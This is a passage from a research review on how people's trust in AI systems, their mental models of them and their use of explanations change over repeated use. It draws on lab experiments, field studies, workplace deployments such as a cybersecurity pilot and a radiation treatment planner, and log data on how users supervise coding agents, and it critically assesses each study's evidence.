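Everyone in this study saw explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations raised trust on any of the three days. The ratings were also running averages from the start of the experiment, so the third day's figures include the first two days. Bernardo and Seva recommend that designers of systems for long-term use prioritize the emotions that explanations evoke. But more trust is not always better, and they do not report whether people trusted the AI more when it was right.

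In the single-session study *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations persuaded people with no previous experience of AI to switch to correct advice in 76.7% of cases, compared with 51.1% for people with experience. The inexperienced participants switched to wrong advice almost as often, so the explanations persuaded them without helping them tell correct advice from wrong. Experience may make people harder to persuade, but people who already use AI probably differ from others in many ways. Only a study that follows the same people over time can separate the effect of experience from those differences.

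### How long understanding takes

If people pay less attention to explanations after two days, it matters how quickly they can learn from them. *X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) included a small test of this. Its system recognises body parts and actions in photographs. A user looks at a blurred photograph and asks questions, such as where the left arm is, and the system responds by uncovering small circles of the picture. It estimates what the user has understood so far and uses that estimate to choose the next circle.

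The researchers then tested whether users could predict what the system would detect in new photographs. They call this measure reliance, but it tests the user's mental model. In the main experiment, with 120 people, those who had used these interactive explanations predicted the system's detections better than those who had seen heatmaps. The heatmap group did no better than people who had no explanation.

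Eight more people took the test after each of several sessions. The system can find a body part directly from the image, by combining smaller parts, or from the surrounding body. It took about 2.5 sessions for people to become significantly better at predicting the direct method, and about 4.5 for the other two.

This suggests that a single session may be too short for people to learn how a complicated system works, but the evidence is weak. Eight people are too few for a reliable estimate of when learning happens. Akula and colleagues describe no comparison group for this part, so people may have improved just because they had taken the same kind of test several times. The participants were also there to study the system, and someone with other work to do might stop reading the explanations well before the fourth session.

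### A bad first session

*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough experiment on trust between sessions, but it did not include explanations. It varied only the accuracy of a system that helped people find a home to rent, so its results show how trust responds to good and bad advice and provide a baseline for what explanations might add.

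The 201 participants completed three sessions, spaced two days apart. In each session they did two searches, each for the only one of 12 homes that met a list of requirements. They could inspect the homes themselves or ask the system, which suggested one as suitable. A correct answer earned them 25 pence. Within a session, the system was either always right or always wrong, which gave eight possible sequences over the three sessions, with about 25 participants in each. Participants rated their trust at the end of every session.

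When the system was wrong in the first session and right in the next two, trust recovered, rising significantly after the second session and again after the third. Tolmeijer and colleagues had expected the damage to last, and they suggest that people may have thought the system was learning. Trust always fell significantly when the system was right in one session and wrong in the next.

Their behaviour recovered less completely. The table shows, for five of the eight sequences, how many of the people who asked for the system's suggestion then submitted it. Each cell gives the figures for the first and second searches of that session.

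| Advice in sessions 1, 2 and 3 | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 35%, 63% | 61%, 65% | 84%, 89% |
| Wrong, right, right | 7%, 31% | 50%, 67% | 53%, 72% |
| Right, wrong, right | 42%, 46% | 41%, 44% | 71%, 93% |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 12%, 0% | 0%, 7% | 67%, 73% |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 0%, 20% | 8%, 20% | 13%, 14% |

People who had a bad first session and a good second one submitted the system's correct suggestion in the third session less often than people for whom it had always been right. But people who had seen two bad sessions accepted correct advice about as readily as people who had seen only one. Many of these figures come from fewer than 20 people, so small differences between rows mean little. Because participants could also check a suggestion against the requirements before submitting it, a high acceptance rate may reflect careful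 checking as well as trust.

People whose first session was good were also more likely to accept wrong advice in the second. In the third row, 41% to 44% of people accepted it, compared with 0% to 20% in the two bottom rows, where the first session had been bad. The rate was 30% to 32% in another group that had a good session followed by two bad ones. However, people who had two good sessions before a bad one accepted the wrong advice in only 11% of cases, perhaps because they had become better at checking by then.

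Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions strongly affect trust, partly because trust was higher when the only good session came first than when it came last. But they compared averages over all three sessions, and such an average favours an early success even if first impressions have no special influence. Take the beta rule from the previous section, start both counts at 2, and let each good or bad session add 1 to the matching count:

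| Order of sessions | Trust after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, wrong | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Both hypothetical users end with the same trust, but their averages differ because an early success raises all three ratings, while a late one raises only the last. The finding therefore shows that people remember earlier sessions, but it doesn't show that they give the first one extra weight. Among the groups with two good sessions and one bad one, the order made no significant difference to average trust.

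A more recent study also gives little support to the idea that first impressions last. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), participants corrected a system's explanations. They saw blurred photographs with a box marking where an image classifier had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In one experiment, the system's errors came mostly in the first or second half of a single session. In the other, they came mostly in the first or second of two consecutive sessions, and participants believed that the developers had updated the model in between.

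Across the two experiments, which had 713 participants in total, the order of errors had a small effect on agreement with the model within a session and none between sessions. It did not change how accurate or trustworthy people considered the model. People may have judged the model afresh because they believed it had been updated, or they may simply have judged each box by looking at the photograph. The sessions followed one another directly, so Pesenti and colleagues tested the effect of a supposed update more than the effect of time.

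### From a paid week to a working year

Some of these results probably hold in the workplace. A noticeable error lowers trust and good performance restores it, both within one session and across several days. This happens with systems as different as a study assistant and a housing search. The size and duration of these changes are much less certain.

One reason is that participants had much less experience with the system than a regular user would. Participants in Vienna used PLANT seven times and saw at most one failure. An employee who consults a system 20 times a day for 220 working days sees 4,400 outputs, including 220 errors if the system is wrong 5% of the time. After that many errors, a notice that the problem is now solved would probably reassure few people.

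A trend over a few days is also weak evidence of what happens later. In the species experiment, the slope between usefulness and trust fell from 2.43 to 0.68 in two days. If it kept falling by the same amount each day, it would be negative by the fourth day, meaning that people who found the system more useful would trust it less. If it kept falling by the same proportion, it would be close to zero by the tenth. It might also have settled at 0.68 already. The published figures give no reason to prefer any one of these possibilities.

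The people and incentives also differ. A participant who dislikes a system can ignore it or leave the study, but an employee may have to use it. In the housing experiment, 26 of the 201 people never asked the system for help, with little consequence for themselves. An employee may also have to answer for a wrong decision or hear from colleagues about errors.

In an experiment with people whose own income was at stake, an early result quickly disappeared. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings, which they used for seven days of normal work. Some drivers saw a single estimate, and others saw an average with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure. Such a range shows how uncertain a prediction is but does not explain the reasons for the prediction.

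| When drivers rated their trust (1 to 5) | Single estimate | Range | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first day of use | 3.34 | 4.18 | Yes |
| Daily ratings during use | 3.16 | 3.52 | No |
| After the last day | 3.59 | 3.52 | No |

A single-session study would have produced only the first row and reported that ranges increase trust. During the week, drivers trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it predicted. Only 33 drivers finished, and more people dropped out of some groups than others. The advantage of ranges may have faded partly because the drivers who disliked the tool most had left.

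Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, followed the trust ratings of 53 people over several weeks of a visual search task. But even a year of such ratings might not reveal a loss of skill. An employee who gradually loses the ability to judge a case alone will catch fewer of the system's errors, even if their trust in it stays the same. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that studies of repeated use mostly examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason well without it. The paper cites research by Riedl and Bogert on chess players, who improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback.

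## Field studies of how users' understanding changes over weeks

Trust ratings do not show whether people understand a system better after a month than on the first day. Researchers have therefore put systems into offices, homes and a yoga class, let people use them in ordinary life, and asked the same people repeatedly how they thought the system worked. Most of these studies are small, but they can show which misunderstandings everyday use corrects when people have other things to do than study the system.

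### Measuring a mental model more than once

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they have to get users to express it. Besides interviews, comprehension questions and prediction tests, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) lists thinking aloud, drawing the system, sorting cards that name its parts or functions, and "teach-back", in which the user explains the system as if to a newcomer.

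*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, reports that researchers usually interview users, sometimes while they work on another task. Diaries are useful between interviews because users can note a surprise when it happens. Sanchez and colleagues warn that the methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so results are hard to compare between studies.

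Researchers score the answers by comparing them with the real system, and the result depends on the measure they use. Suppose a system uses four kinds of input. In the first week, a user names six inputs, two of them correctly. In the sixth week, the user names three, again with two correct. The share of the user's answers that are correct has doubled from 33% to 67%, but the user still knows only half of the system's inputs. The user has dropped some false beliefs without learning of any more inputs that the system uses.

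Asking people the same questions repeatedly can affect their answers. A question about sensors may lead people to look for sensors, and people may repeat last week's answer to seem consistent. Studies also need to run long enough to detect changes. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) measured users' perceptions of a chatbot every week for four weeks, the minimum that earlier work had suggested for detecting nonlinear changes.

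### A display outside the manager's door

*How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) studied eight office workers in a university's human resources department for six weeks. Screens outside their managers' offices showed how interruptible each manager was, on a scale from red to green. For three months beforehand, software had asked the managers once an hour how interruptible they were and had learned which signals went with their answers. The software could detect typing, mouse movements, open windows on the computer, nearby wireless networks and sound, but not whether the door was open or even whether the manager was in the room.

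In one building, the screens also listed up to three signals that had counted most towards the current colour, such as "talking detected". These lists were an early version of the feature-importance explanations that researchers still use. In the other building, staff saw only the colour.

The researchers interviewed each person once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, about a week apart. They asked which signals the system used, how important each one was, how the system combined them, and how this fitted with what the person had recently seen. They also stopped the software from learning further, so that the correct answers stayed the same.

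Participants named fewer signals as the weeks passed, but the average number of correct ones barely changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last. Like the user in the example above, they made their lists more accurate by dropping wrong items. Their reasons for dropping items were not always good. One person was right to rule out cameras, but did so because they were "too Big Brother". Another decided that the system ignored sound, because the colour had not changed after a conversation in the manager's office. In fact, sound was important for all four managers.

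The listed signals did not noticeably improve people's accuracy. Participants who learned of a new signal from the screen usually did not mention it the following week, except when the signal was sound.

People's ideas about how the system combined its signals changed even less. The researchers found four kinds of model:

| How the participant thought the display worked | People |
|---|---|
| It compares current activity with the manager's average | 3 |
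| It identifies the current activity and looks up its importance | 2 |
| It goes through a fixed list of yes-or-no rules | 2 |
| The manager sets the colour by hand | 1 |

The first of these models was closest to the truth, and two of the three people who held it had never seen the list of signals. Participants described essentially the same structure at each interview, and tended to add an exception when the display did something unexpected. One person explained a flickering display by adding a "confused" state to the model.

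The person who thought the manager set the colour believed this to the end, even though they had the screen that listed signals. They took the list as the manager's justification for the colour. When the display was red and the manager was free, they assumed the manager had forgotten to press the key.

This example suggests why beliefs about details are easier to correct than beliefs about structure. An employee can check a belief about an input by watching the screen while the manager talks. But many different structures could produce the same colours, and people can hold on to a wrong one by adding a small assumption. Believing in the wrong structure can also lead people to discard correct details. Someone who believes the system follows fixed rules will take one conversation that leaves the colour unchanged as proof that it ignores sound, but this is very weak evidence if the system weighs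 several signals together.

A list of influential signals does not help much with this, because it leaves out how the system combines them. Tullio and colleagues similarly suggest that their explanations were too low-level to change people's basic understanding of the system.

However, the study had only four people in each building, so it could have missed a fairly large benefit of the explanations. People's accounts were consistent, which the researchers regard as a sign that the interviews were reliable, but people may also have been repeating themselves. Participants also had little reason to figure out how the display worked. They reported relying on it in only nine of the 43 short questionnaires filled in at the screens, and a mistake usually led to nothing worse than a walk down the corridor or an awkward interruption.

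### Fifteen minutes of teaching and five days of use

If everyday use rarely corrects the structure of a mental model, teaching that structure at the start may help. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested this with an internet radio service they had built. Listeners named an artist, and the service played songs by similar artists. Listeners could then adjust the selection by rating songs, saying a song was too mellow, or telling the service to avoid a genre.

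All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on how to operate the radio, and 30 of them, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how it worked. This second lesson covered, for example, how the service judged two artists to be similar from the words people used to describe them. This helps explain why a rare word like "Merseybeat" steers the selection better than a common one like "oldies". Participants then used the radio as they wished until the fifth day, although the researchers asked them to spend at least two hours on it and create three stations.

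On the first and fifth days, participants answered six multiple-choice questions about how to achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. Each question had four possible answers, and participants also stated how many they could rule out. From this, the researchers calculated how sound each person's mental model was:

soundness = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

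Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 1 to 4. Scores can range from −24 to +24, and a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. Someone who guessed at random would score −3 on average with the lowest confidence and −12 with the highest.

The group with the extra lesson scored higher on both days. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations on the first day and almost 1 on the fifth, which is large for a 15-minute lesson. Neither group's average changed significantly between the two days. People who had the lesson kept what they had learned, and the test detected no learning from using the radio among those who hadn't.

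The group without the extra lesson did become more confident, though. Participants in both groups described how they thought the radio chose its songs and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were of their account. The average rose from 4.5 to 5.25 without the extra lesson and fell from 5.6 to 5.3 with it. By the fifth day, the two groups were about equally sure, although the group without the lesson understood the radio much less well. A researcher who had only asked people whether they understood the radio would have concluded that experience had closed the gap in understanding.

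The size of the lesson's effect is less certain than its direction, because the lesson may have prepared people for the test better than for the radio in general. The researchers had planned the lesson around how the radio would respond to each action a listener could take, and the test asked about the same kinds of action.

The experiment also does not show that people never learn from use. Its participants got no explanations while using the radio, whereas the eight people Akula and colleagues tested repeatedly got explanations in every session and improved. Kulesza and colleagues also mention earlier work on gesture-recognition software, in which people learned the most important aspects of the system through repeated use. One possible reason for the difference is that users can tell immediately whether a gesture worked, while a song they dislike gives little indication of what went wrong.

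The link between understanding and satisfaction is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. People with sounder models on the fifth day were not significantly more satisfied with the playlists (p = 0.27), and neither was the group with the extra lesson. The researchers emphasise improvement between the two tests, which accounted for 6% of the variation in satisfaction, narrowly missing significance (p = 0.053), and for 7% of the variation in whether people thought adjusting the radio had been worth the effort (p = 0.041). These were two of several relationships they tested.

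Making adjustments might also have improved people's understanding, rather than the other way round. Kulesza and colleagues consider this unlikely, because people who made more adjustments improved more only if they had received the extra lesson (r = .39, against .01 without it). But with groups of this size, a difference that large between two correlations would arise by chance about one time in eight.

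The lesson did not seem to overwhelm anyone. The 30 people who had it reported no more mental effort than the 32 who had only the basic lesson. By the end of the study, 22 of the 30 were more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32.

### When the system itself changes

The office display and the radio worked the same way throughout, but a mental model that hardly changes becomes more of a problem when the system itself changes. Rueben, Klow and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Mental Models of a Mobile Shoe Rack*, using a non-humanoid robot that stored people's shoes during a yoga class. The researchers changed the robot's rules of behaviour every two weeks and based their analysis on 28 interviews with six people over six weeks.

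People differed in how quickly they revised their models to predict the robot better. Six cases are too few to establish how long a typical person takes to adjust after a change, or which changes are hardest to notice. The researchers intended the study to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

The interviews do show how people fill gaps in their knowledge. Participants borrowed ideas from familiar things, used their imagination, and assumed the robot had senses even when it had no visible sensors for them. Some experimented with it. They also tried to judge whether it acted on its own or somebody was operating it remotely. Similarly, one of the office workers believed that the manager controlled the display. Believing that a person is in control could make a change of rules especially hard to learn from, since any new behaviour can be attributed to the operator.

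Interviews may miss part of how users' understanding changes. In a later commentary, Rueben argued that people may struggle to observe their own thinking about social robots, which would make some self-reports less useful. Asking people to predict what a robot will do next avoids some of that difficulty.

Chat logs provide a far larger sample, although they record what people type rather than what they believe. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated the wording of each request from its content to compare how the same person asked for different things. Most people settled on their own ways of asking within a few sessions and kept to them, but users who switched from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4 began to vary their wording again.

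A change of system can therefore prompt people to explore, at least when they know about it. These users had selected GPT-4 themselves, and some may have switched because they already wanted to try something new. An unannounced update might not have the same effect. Participants in the experiments by Pesenti and colleagues also knew of the update, and earlier errors did not affect how they judged the supposedly updated model.

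### From the dashboard to the exception

People's need for information can change even if the system does not. Jakobi and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability*, equipped 12 households with do-it-yourself smart home systems and studied them for two years. At first, residents used a web dashboard to look for detailed information about what the system was doing. Later they preferred phones or background displays, and paid attention to the system only when something was going wrong, which the researchers call "management by exception". The residents' privacy needs also changed during the study.

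Jakobi and colleagues recommend describing a smart home to its residents in terms of their activities and routines, even if the description is technically incomplete. For example, a message that the heating is off because everyone has left may be more useful to a resident than a list of sensor readings. A study of only the first few weeks might have recommended a detailed dashboard for everybody.

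The shift makes sense if, as *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* suggests, a user's mental model determines what they still need to know. Once residents can predict what the system does on an ordinary day, they learn something new only when it surprises them. They may instead have lost interest without learning much, and a fall in their use of explanations could have either cause.

Exceptions are also when users most need to understand a system's structure. Kulesza and colleagues point out that someone can know how to operate a computer without being able to fix one that fails to start. If everyday use mainly corrects details of a user's understanding, a user who ignores explanations until something breaks will lack the structural knowledge they need.

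Management by exception also depends on users noticing the exceptions. A resident can feel that the heating is off, but in the student support task that Spillner and colleagues used, a wrong prediction about a student looked like a right one. Someone who consults an explanation only after a visible failure would accept many such errors. A designer who removes routine explanations from an advice system therefore needs another way to draw attention to doubtful cases.

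Twelve households are a small sample, and people willing to live with such equipment for two years are probably more patient with technology than most. They could also decide how closely to watch it, a choice that professionals who must answer for their decisions often don't have.

### Language-model assistants

The office display, radio, shoe rack and smart home each did a limited job, and their makers could describe how they worked. A language-model assistant does many jobs and can give different answers to the same question, and researchers have no comparably short description of how it works to score a user's account against. Sanchez and colleagues list how to capture evolving mental models as an open question.

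Researchers can still test specific beliefs, some of which have serious consequences. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who lists private files in a project's "gitignore" file, which tells version-control software to ignore them. If the programmer wrongly believes that an AI coding agent cannot read those files, they may send sensitive data to another company.

Recent long-term studies of AI coding assistants mostly record behaviour or opinions rather than understanding. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed professional engineers for six months, identifies the shortage of research that tracks the same people over time as the most significant gap. An annual survey of developers cannot fill this gap because a different group of people answers each year.

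*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), the largest study to follow individuals, analysed 812,650 conversations that 11,905 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Frequent users wrote more complex messages and used the assistant for more complex tasks than occasional users did. These differences were already present early on, which suggests that they did not come from practice.

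Individual users changed little. The complexity of their messages rose by 6% to 10%, and the share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by at most 2%. Changes across the whole user population were about three times as large, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from people who had joined earlier. Comparing all users in April with all users in September would have made much of this turnover look like learning.

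These results match the older field studies' finding that early patterns persist. They are weaker evidence about mental models, since a person may come to understand an assistant better and still phrase requests the same way. The measure of task completion is also unreliable, because two people who judged a sample of conversations agreed on only 62% of them. At the start of the period, about 62% of the tasks were simple factual look-ups, which require little understanding of the assistant.

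Hicke and Tomlinson also caution that the public chat logs Zhu and colleagues used contain unusually many expert users, and that internet addresses identify individuals imprecisely. Both studies still found stable habits, which is reassuring given these limits. Research on other technology is less uniform. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a three-week study of blind people using a navigation robot, notes that early behaviour often differs substantially from settled use. Users' wording may settle sooner than their decisions about when to accept help.

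*Tailored to you* (2026) found that people rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful over successive sessions, whichever version they used, but it did not test whether they understood the chatbot better. The ratings may have risen because people learned what it did well. However, people also reported feeling closer to the chatbot, which could have raised the ratings without any change in understanding. The radio listeners also became more confident without any measurable gain in understanding.

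Errors may not prompt people to reconsider, either. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of people who use conversational AI in daily life, found that feeling able to do more influenced people's continued use more than errors did. Users who carry on despite errors may have less reason to ask for an explanation than residents whose heating has failed.

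Direct teaching appears to help with language models, as it did with the radio. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), 162 students explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text, before and after training a small model themselves. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the belief that the model searches the web, fell from 37 to 10. More students attributed errors to too little training data or too short a training period, although their understanding was still incomplete. The two tests measured the effect of the lesson, but not whether it would last through months of ordinary use.

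## Explanations in workplaces, observed over months

People who use an AI system at work have other tasks to finish and often have other ways to check its output. Several research teams have observed such people for weeks or months through software logs, interviews and visits. Few of these studies compare people who get explanations with people who don't, so they are better evidence of how professionals use systems that give explanations than of the explanations' effects.

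### Security analysts who rarely opened the explanations

In a pilot, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, added explanations to the software of a working cybersecurity team. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues first described the pilot in *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (2021) and published the full figures in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022).

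The analysts decided whether automated alerts about suspicious files needed further action. Some alerts came from a model that classified files, such as PDFs, as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool displayed a bar chart of the ten file features that had most influenced the model, with red bars for signs of malware and green bars for signs of a harmless file. Analysts could not take in the older explanation display quickly.

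The pilot covered 11 analysts for 36 days before the new tool arrived and 43 days afterwards. To avoid interrupting them, the researchers changed the software to record clicks and cursor movements over the explanations. They also used existing records of the model's predictions, when each analyst viewed an alert, and whether anyone promoted it to an "event" for deeper investigation. The model triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them.

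| | Before the new tool | After |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted events | 9 | 8 |
| Events for which an analyst opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Events on which analysts agreed with the model | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 (the model was uncertain about one) |

Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that analysts made little use of the explanations, which did not improve the accuracy of their decisions. The evidence for low use is good, but the evidence on accuracy is much weaker, because the published figures show whether analysts agreed with the model, not whether they were right. Analysts also opened only four explanations for the events in these figures. The figures leave out the 2,817 alerts that nobody promoted to events, where an explanation might have helped an analyst dismiss a false alarm.

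The pilot provides almost no evidence about trust. The researchers sent all 11 analysts a 16-item questionnaire, and only one completed it. The 2021 paper's summary still says that the tool increased trust, while the 2022 version says only that it was intended to.

Some of the reasons for the low use were practical. The model's verdict appeared in the analysts' main program, but they had to switch to another program and expand a menu to see the explanation. Some analysts missed the researchers' one-day training session and later gave that as their reason for not using the tool.

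A better location might not have been enough, though, since analysts had seldom opened the old explanations either. Their job was to judge the file rather than the model. Other software dealt with easy cases automatically, so the files that reached the analysts were often ones on which several detection systems disagreed. Studying how one of those systems reached its result could take longer than examining the file. The analysts also seemed to trust the model's output already, as one piece of information among several.

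Ignoring an explanation can therefore be a sensible use of time, and it does not always mean that interest has faded. Participants in Bernardo and Seva's species experiment studied the explanations on the first day and skimmed them by the third, but these analysts had never made explanations part of their routine. A researcher who visited only once, months after the launch, could not tell whether people had lost interest in the explanations or had never used them routinely.

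Explanations may be more useful to other people in the same organisation. In a follow-up study, the researchers interviewed three people who maintained or supported the model and therefore needed to find its mistakes. These three were more interested in the explanations, but all of them wanted a confidence score, which was missing. Some feature names, such as "pdf text keyword view", were also hard to interpret, and the chart did not show which part of the file had triggered a feature.

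These interviews showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If a maintainer treats an analyst's agreement as independent confirmation, both can miss the same mistake.

### From demonstrations to live measures

Professionals can welcome an explanation in a demonstration and still have trouble using it. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for cybersecurity analysts at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that predicts whether a file of computer code contains machine learning. The tool highlights words that counted for or against the prediction, using estimates from two popular methods, SHAP and LIME. Sandia's bar chart also used a version of SHAP.

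People who saw the tool considered any kind of explanation helpful. One asked whether the model should rely on words like "print", which occur in many kinds of programs. But the two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, sometimes contradicted each other, with SHAP marking a word as strong support for the prediction and LIME marking the same word as strong evidence against it. The researchers had hoped that using two methods would make the explanations more robust, but the disagreements confused users.

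Some analysts also expected the explanations to retrain the model and correct its mistakes automatically. Others found it tedious to inspect highlighted words file by file and wanted a less disruptive summary. Suh and colleagues present these as early impressions from demonstrations, before any formal evaluation. These impressions cannot show what analysts would do after months with the tool, but they suggest that moving an explanation to a more visible place would solve only some of its problems.

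In *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that explanations need repeated adjustment with people who know the work. They draw on a multi-year project with child welfare staff, who screen calls about children at possible risk, and a newer project with engineers who maintain wind turbines. The staff had little time to give feedback and often could not tell which kind of explanation would help them. The researchers therefore worked through "bridges", people who understand both the work and the model. These were social scientists in child welfare and a team of data analysts at the turbine company.

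Zytek and colleagues also concluded that formal user studies take too much of professionals' time and miss much of the complexity of real decisions. For the turbines, they planned to track figures that the company could collect during normal work. The model predicts when a brake pad will fail, and engineers decide whether to send someone up the turbine to look. The researchers considered three measures:

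- the total time that turbines are out of action;
- the number of brake pad failures, compared with the number of inspections;
- the share of the model's alerts that engineers investigate further.

Each measure has a drawback. Downtime has many causes besides brake pads. Failures are rare, at about one a month across all turbines. Even if that rate didn't change, a three-month trial would have one failure or none about 20% of the time, which could easily look like an improvement. The researchers considered the share of alerts investigated the most promising measure, because it is easy to track and reflects engineers' decisions. But like an agreement rate, it can rise without the decisions improving.

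The plan was to collect data for one to three months and compare them with earlier periods that had similar conditions, but this evaluation had not begun when the paper was written. This comparison could show whether the whole system was useful, but if the model and its explanations were introduced together, it could not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model.

### A year with an AI treatment planner

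A decline in checking can also go unnoticed because the usual performance figures look good. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) studied the first 12 months of an AI system for planning radiation treatment at a hospital group with five sites in North America. The system, which the paper calls RadPlan, proposes a radiation dose for each part of the body, and staff then adjust the plan so that it destroys the tumour while sparing healthy tissue.

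The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (the specialists who draw up the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers logged the system's use and held 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud while working. They also ran five workshops, in months 2, 3, 6, 8 and 11, and 24 interviews across the year.

Planning became 15% faster, and the plans were slightly better. But several dosimetrists began to explore fewer alternatives to RadPlan's first suggestion. One dosimetrist, who had usually made three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two because the AI's plan looked "good enough". She later said in an interview that she might be skipping some of her usual "tinkering".

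The paper's evidence for its various findings differs greatly in strength:

| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Planning was 15% faster | Performance figures |
| Dosimetrists made fewer alternative plans | Observation, with one case described in detail |
| Clinicians' intuition was "rusting" | Clinicians' own accounts |
| Dosimetrists became slower at planning by hand | Admissions from at least three of them by month 9 |
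| Planning without AI took longer than it used to | An informal exercise with a couple of dosimetrists |

The exercise comes closest to a test of skill. The dosimetrists completed their plans, but the researchers report no timings from before RadPlan, so the comparison with the past seems to rest on memory. The exercise also had too few participants to show much about the rest of the staff.

The interviews are weaker evidence of change than their timing suggests. The participant list shows that each of the 24 interviews was with a different person, so comparing early interviews with late ones means comparing different people. Some participants attended several workshops, and people can describe how their own work has changed, but such accounts depend on memory and may reflect what colleagues have said since.

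Some of the speed gain may come from the reduced checking, because making fewer alternative plans saves time. That could be worthwhile if RadPlan's first suggestion is as good as the best of three manual plans. The observed plans stayed within acceptable limits, and the researchers saw no errors result from the change. But staff might become less able to recognise or replace a bad plan if RadPlan produced one.

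People relaxed their checking more in some cases than in others. Even sceptics tended to accept RadPlan's plans for simple tumours, while a senior oncologist ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. According to the researchers, less experienced staff were more likely to trust it in complex cases too. Veterans' reliance may therefore have been reasonably well calibrated and newcomers' poorly so, but the study did not measure either group's decisions against a known right answer.

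### Showing what colleagues decided

After a few months, some staff said they were accepting suggestions without knowing why RadPlan had made them. They asked for better explanations and for help deciding when to rely on the system. In response, Ehsan and colleagues added information showing who had made which decision in earlier cases, when, and why. Only clinicians could see these records, and they could hide their names.

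Unlike a heatmap or a list of features, this tells clinicians little about how the model works, but it shows where colleagues departed from the model's advice and what information was not available to the model. For example, a patient from abroad might have a visa that limits how long treatment can last, and RadPlan's data does not include this limit. A clinician who sees that a colleague changed the plan for this reason can look out for the same problem in the next case.

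Participants said the layer stopped them from following RadPlan blindly and helped keep their manual skills sharp. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. These reports are encouraging, but they come from the users themselves, and the team might have caught some of the breaches without the layer.

The study had no control group, so it cannot isolate the layer's effect. While the layer was in use, staff were also gaining experience with RadPlan and attending workshops about the risks of relying on it too much. The workshops alone could have made people more careful. Workshop participants reviewed the layer's records in the sixth month, so it was available by then, but dosimetrists were still reporting a loss of skill in the ninth. The layer may have slowed that loss or made no difference. Introducing it at the five sites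 at different times, in random order, would have provided a comparison.

The participants also had a reason to value evidence that RadPlan needed supervision. Some feared for their professional standing, and one team used the layer's records to argue against a staff cut. Their accounts may still be true, but these motives are another reason to want a measure that doesn't depend on those accounts.

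### New and experienced users of AI agents

Logs can provide such a measure for far more people. The largest recent sets cover AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Coding agents often ask for permission before each step, and users can also interrupt them, so the logs record two forms of supervision.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by how many sessions they have completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

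Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong, which would not necessarily be a decline in oversight. However, interruptions are an imperfect measure of vigilance. Users supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention.

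As with the Copilot users in Hicke and Tomlinson's study, new and experienced users can differ even if no individual has changed. Suppose 80% of new users are occasional users who skip approvals in 15% of their sessions, and the other 20% are enthusiasts who skip them in 40%. The average for new users is then 20%. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 40%, without anyone changing their behaviour. Anthropic's comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day and probably differed from typical users from the start.

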